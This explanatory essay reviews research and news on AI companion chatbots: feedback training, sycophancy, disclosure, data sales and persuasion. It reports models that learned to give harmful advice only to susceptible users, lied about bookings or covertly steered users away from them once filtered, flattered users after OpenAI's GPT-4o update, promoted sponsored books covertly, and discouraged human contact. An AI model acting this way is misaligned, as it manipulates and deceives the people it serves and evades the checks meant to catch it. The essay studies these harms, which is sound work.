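In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. That is unrealistic for therapy conversations, where many people would value honest advice. Williams and colleagues then had most users reward good advice and only a minority reward encouragement. The users' profiles described the minority as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent.

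Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to do so with those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the highest average rating, because treating all users the same way would have lost the approval of one group or the other.

The word "gullible" could have made susceptible users too easy to identify, so the researchers varied the clues and made half of the users susceptible. In one version, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the others, and the model learned to target the susceptible users even faster. In another, both groups began with identical messages and the model had to tell them apart as they talked. By the end of training, 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with the others. Companion apps store this kind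 of personal detail. A developer that trains a model on feedback while letting it see these details could teach it to treat some users worse without labelling anyone as vulnerable.

#### Safety measures that partly failed

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem in any case. When 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy-talk model scored the same on the tests as it had before training.

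In the other approach, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations before each round of training. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in all four settings. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the model still learned to behave badly from the borderline ones that remained. In booking help, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it began to steer users away from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This is harder to catch than a lie about a booking, which the user will discover when they try to travel.

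Having the model write out its reasoning before replying didn't help much either, because it nearly always justified the harmful replies as good for the user.

#### What simulated users can establish

The most serious limit of the experiment is that language models played all the users, so we can't estimate from it how many real people would give a thumbs-up to encouragement to gamble. Some of the rules also made the result more likely. Users who took the risky action always had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings, and the booking tool never worked. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does.

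The conversations were also much shorter than a relationship with a companion. They lasted one or two turns because training on conversations of up to ten turns proved unstable. The models were small, although the researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The training rewarded ratings rather than time spent or return visits, so the results apply to companions only if some harmful replies also keep people talking or bring them back.

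The experiment therefore strongly supports the claim that if even a few users reward harmful replies, and something in the conversation distinguishes them from other users, ordinary training can teach a model to give harmful replies specifically to them.

Meta's work with real users provides milder examples of the same process. Nie and colleagues found that people often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. Correcting the signal did not always fix the problem. In one test, they hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could no longer favour them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chatbot was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

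### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

An update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, illustrates nearly all of this argument. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it the following Monday. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

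OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

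OpenAI made mistakes in choosing to release the new version as well as in training it. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. It chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

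OpenAI had better data than anyone outside the company and was admitting a mistake, so its account deserves some weight. But it called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. The case is good evidence that a version can win users' approval in tests and still serve them badly, in violation of the developer's written principles, but weaker evidence that thumbs-ups were the main cause. Because the signal measured approval rather than time spent, the case also provides little evidence about what training for longer conversations would do.

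The ChatGPT update also shows that drift isn't inevitable. The main reward signal had held sycophancy back until the update weakened it, so the argument must also assume that nothing else in training counteracts the drift strongly enough. OpenAI saw the problem within two days, changed ChatGPT's instructions that Sunday night and took about 24 hours to restore the old version. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. In August 2025 it said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness.

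Gradual changes are harder to notice than sudden ones. Over 15 versions of Meta's social chatbot, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, while the share that sounded preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. Nie and colleagues count both changes as improvements, and users may well agree. But the same figures could also result from a chatbot becoming less willing to disagree with users or warn them.

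### Reputation and lawsuits

Companies also have reputations to protect, and regulators have begun to treat sycophancy as a safety problem. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general urged more than a dozen technology companies to adopt stronger safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies. A month later, Kentucky sued Character.AI, becoming the first US state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

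Newly unredacted parts of Kentucky's complaint allege that in 2025 some of Character.AI's characters encouraged users to starve or injure themselves, as Oberoi (2026) reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*. The circumstances of the conversations are unclear. The allegations don't show that training for engagement was to blame, and some of the quoted replies were insults rather than flattery. Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for users in crisis. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour and couldn't, though one journalist's test would be unlikely to find something that happens only with certain characters or users.

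Outside pressure can therefore change a companion, even when the change reduces engagement. But Character.AI introduced its restrictions only after a mother sued the company in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. Lawsuits and headlines tend to follow harm that is severe and leaves a record in the chat logs. They are unlikely when a companion causes each user to lose half an hour of sleep a night.

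## Why people disclose so much to companions

Training on feedback from all users teaches a model what works on users in general, or on those who share a recognisable trait. A companion needs facts about a particular person to fit its replies to them, and most of those facts come from the person's own messages. Users have good reasons for self-disclosure, which means telling another party private facts, thoughts or feelings. For example, someone who wants useful advice about a divorce has to mention it. The same messages also give the company a detailed record of what the user fears and wants.

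Personalisation means fitting replies to one user, using stored facts, past chats or a chosen persona. Responsiveness is how far the chatbot seems to understand, value and promptly answer the user. Either can occur without the other. Suppose Sam writes that his father is back in hospital. "That sounds frightening. How are you holding up?" is responsive. Responsiveness needs only the current message, so a companion could send this reply to a stranger. "Hi Sam! Shall we talk about your favourite band?" uses stored facts but ignores his message. "Is it his heart again?" is both responsive and personalised, and the companion can ask it only because Sam mentioned his father's first heart attack weeks ago. Personalisation usually depends on earlier disclosures like this one.

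People are fairly comfortable telling chatbots personal things, even chatbots with little warmth. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), about 2,000 UK adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Their comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100, while other signs of attachment, such as sadness when a conversation ended, averaged between 42 and 50. Some versions of the chatbot showed relationship-seeking behaviour, such as simulated emotion and signs of personal investment. Comfort with disclosure was only 2.5 points higher with these than with cold, formal versions, so most of it must come from something else, perhaps including trust in the researchers who ran the trial.

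### Chatbots that confide first

People tend to confide in those who confide in them. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) found that this reciprocity also affects what people reveal to a computer. In one exchange, the screen displayed a remark that the computer could run at up to 266 MHz but rarely got used to its full potential, followed by a question about the participant's biggest disappointment in life. People who saw such remarks disclosed more than people who saw only the questions. A remark about processor speed reveals nothing private, so reciprocity may not require people to believe that the machine has feelings.

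*Disclosure decisions*, by Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues, retested the idea in 2026 with an online survey of 1,276 people in the UK. The survey had 18 questions on subjects such as drug use, sexual preferences and medical conditions, and participants could decline any of them. Each participant received one of 27 versions, which varied the order of the questions, the remark before each one and what participants were told about other people's answers.

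| Feature of the survey | Version | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Mildest first | 93.9% |
| | Random | 91.4% |
| | Most invasive first | 89.8% |
| Remark before each question | Reason for asking | 93.3% |
| | Unrelated fact | 90.9% |
| | None | 92.0% |
| What others did | Over 90% had answered | 94.0% |
| | Under 45% had answered | 89.4% |
| | No information | 91.8% |

Unrelated facts did no better than saying nothing, which counts against the idea that people will disclose something in return for any piece of information. But the facts were bland statements about a fictional data company, such as how many countries it operated in, whereas Moon's remark about wasted potential at least resembled an expression of disappointment. The significance tests are also hard to reconcile with the averages, since a gap of 1.3 points was borderline significant and one of 1.1 points was nowhere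 near it. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how people respond to a chatbot that appears to confide in them.

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test with chatbots, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve chatbots, made by pairing each of four sets of instructions with each of three language models. Participants learned the study's full purpose only afterwards. The ordinary chatbots had no instructions to collect personal data. The direct ones asked for it at every turn, and the benefit-first ones dealt with the user's request before asking. The reciprocal ones also dealt with the request and asked for data, but added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences, acceptance of the user's feelings and assurances of confidentiality.

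The direct and benefit-first chatbots collected the most details, in similar amounts. The reciprocal chatbots collected fewer, though still far more than the ordinary ones, which seldom asked for any. Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal approach the most effective, which is true only if effectiveness includes arousing little suspicion as well as collecting many details. Participants trusted the reciprocal chatbots as much as the ordinary ones. They also saw less privacy risk in them than in the direct and benefit-first chatbots, and lied to them less. The researchers checked a sample of people who admitted giving false details and confirmed 40 cases, 33 with a direct or benefit-first chatbot and 4 with a reciprocal one. Because the count of details included false ones, the reciprocal chatbots probably trailed by less in true details than the totals suggest.

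All three designs asked for personal data about equally often, so much of their lead over the ordinary chatbots comes from asking. The sympathetic manner seems to have made people more honest and less wary, without making them reveal more. The trial can't show which part of that manner mattered, because the instructions combined so many. It counted the details people revealed, most often age, hobbies and country, and that count is a poor guide to how readily someone will talk about grief or shame.

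Real companions go further than Zhan's chatbots by claiming experiences of their own. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) followed a script in each of five apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Characters commonly expressed vulnerability and longing from the first conversation. Replika also keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away, and some entries seem to prompt the user to discuss a particular topic or reveal more. The study covered only what new users see and did not measure how they respond.

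### Gradual deepening

According to social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, relationships develop as people move from safe subjects to private ones. Someone might mention a bad day at work, then a difficult boss, and only much later the fear of being a failure. A good response to one disclosure makes the next one feel less risky.

Moon found that the order of questions affected disclosure, and Themistocleous and colleagues got more answers by starting with the mildest questions. The difference between their best and worst orders was about 4 percentage points, or three quarters of one question out of 18. But an earlier experiment they cite found that starting with the most invasive questions worked better. A 15-minute survey can also hardly represent a relationship that develops over months.

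In the longer UK trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some people to discuss emotional and personal subjects and others to discuss government policy. The emotional group was 4.2 points more comfortable disclosing in the first week and 9.3 points more comfortable by the fourth. This fits the theory, although the trial measured how comfortable people said they were, not what they revealed. Over the same month, people's ratings of feeling connected and understood fell by about 1.7 points a week on average. People therefore seem able to grow more comfortable disclosing without feeling that the chatbot understands them better.

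### No judgement and no closing time

People may confide in companions partly because they can admit to something like a relapse without seeing a friend's disappointment or becoming the subject of gossip. Conversation itself also seems to encourage disclosure. Zhan and colleagues found that more than 90% of people who talked to a data-collecting chatbot disclosed something. Only 24% of those given a form filled in any of it, even though it offered a more personalised chat in exchange for personal details. Neither group was talking to a person, so the absence of a human listener can't explain the difference. Perhaps ignoring a direct question feels ruder than leaving a box empty.

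People using a computer can still care what others think. In the survey by Themistocleous and colleagues, participants answered more questions after reading that most others had answered, and fewer after reading that most had declined. They may have taken other people's refusals as a sign of risk, or not wanted to stand out.

In 2018, Ho, Hancock and Miner had people talk about either feelings or facts with a partner they believed to be a chatbot or a person. Talking about feelings helped people about as much when they thought the partner was a chatbot as when they thought it was a person. The result suggests that a chatbot can serve as a confidant, but not that people prefer one because it can't judge them.

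Companions are also available at three in the morning, when a worry is fresh and friends are asleep. This gives people more chances to disclose, but they can be forthcoming without it. Zhan's participants gave personal details in a single session to a chatbot they had never used before. To isolate the effect of overnight availability, researchers could close an app overnight for randomly chosen users and check whether they confided less in total or just waited until morning.

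### Memory and the disclosure loop

Memory makes earlier disclosures useful in later conversations. A user who has explained a family quarrel once can mention "what my brother did" without explaining it again. Developers treat this as a selling point. Rauh and colleagues found claims of "infinite" memory among the five apps. Paradot displayed a message that the character was creating memories, then offered a paid upgrade before the user could see them.

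Critics fear a loop in which disclosure improves personalisation, which encourages further disclosure. Suppose that each private fact a user reveals improves the replies enough to bring out another *g* facts on average. Those bring out *g*² more, and so on, so the first fact eventually produces

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

facts in total, as long as *g* is below 1. If *g* is 0.5, the loop doubles the amount disclosed. If it is 0.1, the loop adds only 11%. For *g* to be large, disclosure has to make the replies noticeably better fitted to the user, and better-fitted replies have to make people reveal more.

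The UK trial casts doubt on how much stored information improves a conversation. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some of the chatbots access to the user's earlier chats. Access made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot. These ratings don't measure disclosure, so someone might still tell more to a chatbot that remembers without enjoying it more. But if people barely notice the benefit of being remembered, they have less reason to keep sharing facts about themselves.

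One possible explanation is that warm behaviour alone makes a chatbot seem personalised. "It sounds as though this has been weighing on you for a while" seems to come from someone who knows the user, but it suits almost anyone who is upset. In the trial, relationship-seeking versions scored 10.3 points higher than cold ones on perceived understanding, which included the feeling that the AI was aware of the user's thoughts. People may therefore feel known mostly because the chatbot is responsive.

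The trial's format could also explain the result. Conversations lasted five to ten minutes, some were about policy, and participants could repeat anything important themselves. Memory may matter more after a year with one character, when there is far more to forget. If warmth substitutes for memory, access to past chats should help a cold chatbot more than a warm one. Memory should instead start to matter for both kinds of chatbot as the relationship goes on if the short conversations explain the result.

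Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 439 Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. People who used chatbots more intensively in the first survey disclosed more in the second. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in early intensity was associated with 0.28 standard deviations more disclosure later. Early disclosure didn't predict later intensity (the estimate was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero), later use for companionship, or whether people were still using Character.AI.

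These results support a simpler account, in which people who make a chatbot part of their daily lives tell it more. They fit less well with the idea that confiding in a companion draws people into heavier use. Early disclosure did predict later disclosure (0.14). A feedback loop could explain this, but so could some people being consistently more open than others.

The study can't rule out a faster loop, since two surveys a year apart could miss one that ends within the first month. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 743 did not complete the second. Disclosure in the first survey also only weakly predicted disclosure a year later, so the measure may be too noisy to reveal a small effect. Still, neither study offers much support for a strong loop, and there is better evidence that disclosure comes from frequent, emotional conversation than from stored facts.

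### What companies may do with intimate chats

People reveal more when they think a conversation is private, and chatbots readily assure them that it is. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me". A language model produces such a sentence because a confidant would be likely to say it. The company's privacy policy determines what happens to the chat, and its terms may be quite different.

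Companies can use chats to supply a companion's memory, train models and choose advertisements, if their policies and the law allow it. These policies are often broad or unclear. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky and Nomi reserved the right to use data for "any purpose", which conflicts with the EU rule that companies must specify why they collect it. HiWaifu's terms were ambiguous about sharing messages with other companies, and apps' policies often didn't make clear whether conversations could be used to train models. The researchers compare these problems with those that led Italy to fine the company behind Replika.

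A company can also sell its users' chats when it sells itself, as Character.AI's bankruptcy has shown. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous". Parts of the policy suggested the company could sell at least some chat histories. Yet when users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot said it would share nothing without their permission.

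Hong reports that the records on offer included IP addresses, location-related data and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged, as well as the chats. If someone had talked about suicide, a new owner might therefore receive both the conversation and the company's assessment of them. California's attorney general argued that Character.AI had promised not to sell users' data and that bankruptcy was no excuse for breaking the promise.

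The company maintains in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the sale is not to a data buyer, because the chats go with a platform that will keep running. This is reasonable, since many of the people who confided in a companion would feel the loss if it no longer had their past conversations. But a buyer that needs the chats to keep a character running doesn't necessarily need the right to use them for anything else.

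The court has some power to protect users. North Carolina's attorney general, in a statement included in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), says it ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of their data and advise on the consequences. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge approved the opening bid only on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, compares the case to that of 23andMe, a genetic testing company that also entered Chapter 11 holding intimate data. In both cases, customers handed over the information for one purpose, and a struggling company could then sell it.

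Excluding under-18s' chats from the sale won't remove everything that came from them. Character.AI also offered its models and training data for sale or licence, and Jones argues that the court should first establish whether the company had the right to collect that data. If the company trained a model on a teenager's conversations, deleting the account doesn't undo the training. The exclusion may also miss teenagers who gave a false date of birth.

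## How companions influence beliefs, purchases and relationships

A companion that knows what a user fears and wants could use that knowledge to change the user's mind, sell them something or keep them away from their friends. Influence can also be good, as when a friend talks someone into seeing a doctor. Whether a companion respects the user depends on how it influences them.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

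In the strict sense, persuasion gives people reasons that they can weigh and reject. Coercion takes away their acceptable alternatives, usually with a threat. Manipulation leaves the alternatives open but steers the choice by bypassing the person's own judgement. Experimenters use "persuasion" more loosely. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines it as altering someone's belief, position or opinion, which covers changing someone's mind with either a good argument or a trick.

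In a well-known 2019 account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as deliberately and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting a weakness, such as loneliness. Research on "dark patterns", interface designs that work against the user, focuses instead on who gains. In their audit of five companion apps, Rauh and colleagues count a design as a dark pattern if it alters users' choices or information in a way that benefits the designer at the expense of users' welfare, whatever the designer intended.

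Suppose Maya has quarrelled with her sister, and her companion sends one of these invented messages:

- Honest advice: "You did forget her birthday. I'd start by apologising."
- Flattery: "You've done nothing wrong. You're the most generous person I know."
- A plea: "Please don't go to her party. I'd be so lonely here."

Both accounts approve of the advice, which gives Maya a reason that she can check.

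The flattery is harder to classify because Maya enjoys it and may well know that it is flattery. On the covert-influence account, whether it is manipulative depends on what she doesn't know, for example that the developer trained the companion on ratings that reward agreement. On the welfare account, the flattery was a dark pattern if she keeps paying for the app and loses touch with her sister, but harmless if they make up anyway. It seems odd that the same sentence could become manipulative months after the companion sent it.

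Maya knows that software doesn't get lonely and suspects that the company wants her to spend the evening on the app, but her companion's plea makes her feel guilty, and she stays home from the party. Nothing was hidden from her, so this isn't manipulation on the covert-influence account, even though she changed her mind out of guilt rather than for a reason. On the welfare account, it is manipulation if she would have been better off at the party. It isn't coercion, because she could have gone without losing anything.

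Requiring a deliberate act is also a problem for language models, because training can produce a model that exploits a weakness without anyone at the company intending it. The welfare account avoids this problem, but it would also count a badly written price list as manipulation if it accidentally costs users money. Manipulation is better defined as influence that works by exploiting a weakness or bypassing a person's judgement, whether or not the person notices it or is harmed by it. By this definition, the plea is manipulative, and so is the flattery if it works because Maya craves approval.

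### What agreeable chatbots do to people in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how sycophancy affects people who are in conflict with someone. They first gave 11 general language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time on average.

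The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the difference an agreeable chatbot made, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
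|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Wish to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, which are the best guide to ordinary use. Willingness to apologise or otherwise make amends fell by about 10%, while the wish to return rose by 13%. A wish to return after one conversation is much weaker than the dependence mentioned in the paper's title.

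Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with a disapproving one, because participants often read "neutral" replies as approval. Their experiments therefore can't separate the effect of agreement, which may make people stubborn, from that of criticism, which may make them contrite. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot and used a second step to remove approving language from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. This suggests that criticism accounts for part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found, although blame is not the same as willingness to apologise.

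Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Those in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. By the end, people with the affirming version felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people. The gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51, compared with 5.70, but spent no less time with others.

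A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers planned satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. They also chose topics where approval could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so casual conversation would probably have less effect. But the chatbot kept no memory between conversations, and three weeks is short compared with many companion relationships.

Letting users choose a chatbot's manner may not solve the problem. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because it seemed to understand them best, and were no more likely than people who chose another version to cite useful advice as a reason.

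All these experiments used general chatbots, so applying them to companions is an extrapolation. Cheng and colleagues tested one relevant difference by comparing warm, human-like replies with neutral ones. Neither warmth nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed the effect of agreement on their judgement or their willingness to repair relationships. Even a cold companion might therefore have this effect if it always took the user's side. But varying the tone of a single reply is a weak test of how people respond to a character they have known for a year.

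Interviews offer some evidence from longer relationships. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman turned to her companion more often because she could count on it to take her side against her boyfriend. Another told her companion that she gave up easily, and it replied that retreating was "a very smart thing to do". She came to trust it more and sought its judgement more often. These accounts fit the experimental results, but they can't show how the women would have behaved with a less agreeable companion.

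### Whether personal data make a chatbot more persuasive

Salvi and colleagues paired 900 people with either GPT-4 or a human opponent for short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after each debate.

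When GPT-4 had the personal data, participants had 81.2% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with the opponent's side than when they debated a human who had no data. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which could easily be chance. The 81.2% figure reflects both the switch from a human to GPT-4 and the use of personal data. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of the data, which raised the odds by about 48.7% (1.812 / 1.219 = 1.487).

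The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) acknowledged a calculation error in *Author Correction* and reported that the difference was not significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% reduction in the odds to a 127.6% increase, so the experiment is compatible with anything from no benefit to a very large one.

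*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more precise estimate of the effect of personalisation, based on 76,977 UK adults who discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Giving the model information about the person, or training it on such information, moved opinions by a further 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method of personalisation added more than one point. By comparison, a model given a simple instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points, and one told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

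Training a model to persuade also had a larger effect than giving it personal data. Like Chai, which used a reward model to choose among four candidate replies, Hackenburg and colleagues used one to choose among at least 12, but they trained it to predict changes of opinion. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive, with a smaller gain for the leading commercial ones. A developer that wanted to change users' opinions would therefore achieve more by training the model to persuade than by giving it their personal details. But the model would be less accurate, because the techniques that made models more persuasive also led them to make more false claims.

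Evidence from 2026 on whether personalisation makes appeals more persuasive is still mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one of two studies, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worst in both. A companion that misremembers a user might therefore be less persuasive than one that remembers nothing. Chatbots can also be highly persuasive without personal data. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI beat elite debaters, a group that included four world champions.

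*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations closer to those people have with companions. Researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot had either a memory of earlier conversations, a profile of the person drawn from a long questionnaire, or no information about them. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated conversation than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how receptive they were to advice and what they shared, and memory and the questionnaire had different effects.

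A chatbot's memory may affect users' relationship with it more than it affects how persuasive any single argument is. Akbulut and colleagues note that in the four-week UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, access to past chats made people more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool. But people who like a chatbot more don't always do what it suggests. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing how much they gave to charity.

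The evidence so far gives little reason to think that a companion could win a political argument by knowing a user's age and job. Much less is known about how companions could use the intimate facts they collect to persuade users. Knowing that a user fears ending up alone is unlikely to help a companion argue about school uniforms, but it could help a great deal in persuading the user to stay in for the evening.

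### Sales pressure inside the relationship

Chatbots can steer purchases even without a relationship with the user. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book using either a search engine or one of five leading language models. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing by chance would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. To calculate the detection score, they took the share of the books each participant identified as promoted that really were, gave zero to anyone who noticed no bias, and averaged the results.

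| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

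The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. This weakens the idea that influence works only when hidden, although many people seem to have missed the promotion even when it was labeled. The chatbot that promoted books covertly was also less effective than the one that promoted them openly.

Participants could swap their book for a dollar. Those who had used a persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as everyone else, so they don't seem to have valued their books less. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot. Some people evidently objected to the influence once they understood it, but most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

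Companion apps mostly sell their own extras, and Rauh and colleagues found that some apps present these as part of the relationship. Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens. The companion also reacts happily when the user buys something for it, so buying an outfit can feel like giving a present. All five apps use virtual currencies, which make real spending harder to track. Replika, Linky and Paradot also assign the relationship a level, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy".

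Rauh and colleagues' annotators disagreed over whether a character's message of thanks after a purchase was a dark pattern. Their disagreement is understandable because the same message may affect users differently. Someone who bought an outfit because it looked good may simply enjoy the thanks. But if a user feels responsible for the character's happiness, they may buy another outfit to avoid disappointing it, and then the app is exploiting a weakness. The audit documents how the apps present purchases but doesn't measure whether this makes people spend more. Companies could find out by showing the companion on the subscription screen to only half of their users.

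One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees described a more direct link between emotion and payment. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would angrily block her and she had to win him back. This quickly used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay for more. The company earned money from these quarrels, but it is unclear from her account whether the developer designed them to sell messages or the model was just imitating a stormy romance.

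Other users consider their money well spent. An autistic interviewee had a companion that claimed to be autistic too and to have a family that didn't understand it. He found this helped his mental health and thought the $40 he paid was worth it. The companion's past was invented, but he knew he was talking to an AI, so it isn't obvious that anyone deceived him.

### Claims that only the companion understands

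Some companions present themselves as more understanding than the people in a user's life. When one interviewee's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how much it meant to her and promised to stay by her side even if others didn't understand her. This could be ordinary comfort, which a human friend might well have offered too. It becomes more worrying if a companion responds this way after every family disagreement, because the user then has less and less reason to talk to her parents. Chen and Hiniker suggest that such messages may keep some people from seeking support elsewhere, but they didn't measure whether this happened.

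Another interviewee told her companion that she would rather go out and talk to people. It agreed that this might be good for her, but added that until then she would always have it, implying that she could do without human contact.

The evidence is too limited to show how common such messages are, because Chen and Hiniker recruited partly among people who had posted about their relationships online and let participants choose which chats to share. Six of the 16 had used general assistants such as ChatGPT as partners, so the behaviour isn't unique to companion apps. It also doesn't always originate with the company. One woman's Character.AI companion, which another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a novel, criticised her dress before a party because it would attract attention.

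Chen and Hiniker also cite a 2026 randomised trial in which having an AI companion drew time and energy away from human relationships for some groups. The trial is stronger evidence of an effect than interviews are. But it doesn't establish that discouraging messages were responsible, because a companion takes up time even if it never criticises anyone.

A companion's expressions of jealousy can affect what users do without keeping them away from other people. One woman's companion objected when she mentioned her real boyfriend, so she began calling him her "boy best friend", which drew a slightly better response. She still travelled to his city to see him, and the app sent notifications asking why she was with someone else and claiming "I could be better". She disliked the possessiveness.

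## What companion apps do when a user tries to leave

During a conversation, it is hard to tell whether a companion is good company or is just keeping the user from other things, such as sleep. A goodbye makes this easier to judge, because the user has said they want to leave. Researchers can check whether the companion's reply accepts this or tries to keep the user talking, and whether the user then leaves. If the user stays, researchers need to find out why, since people sometimes change their minds for good reasons and staying doesn't prove that the companion manipulated them.

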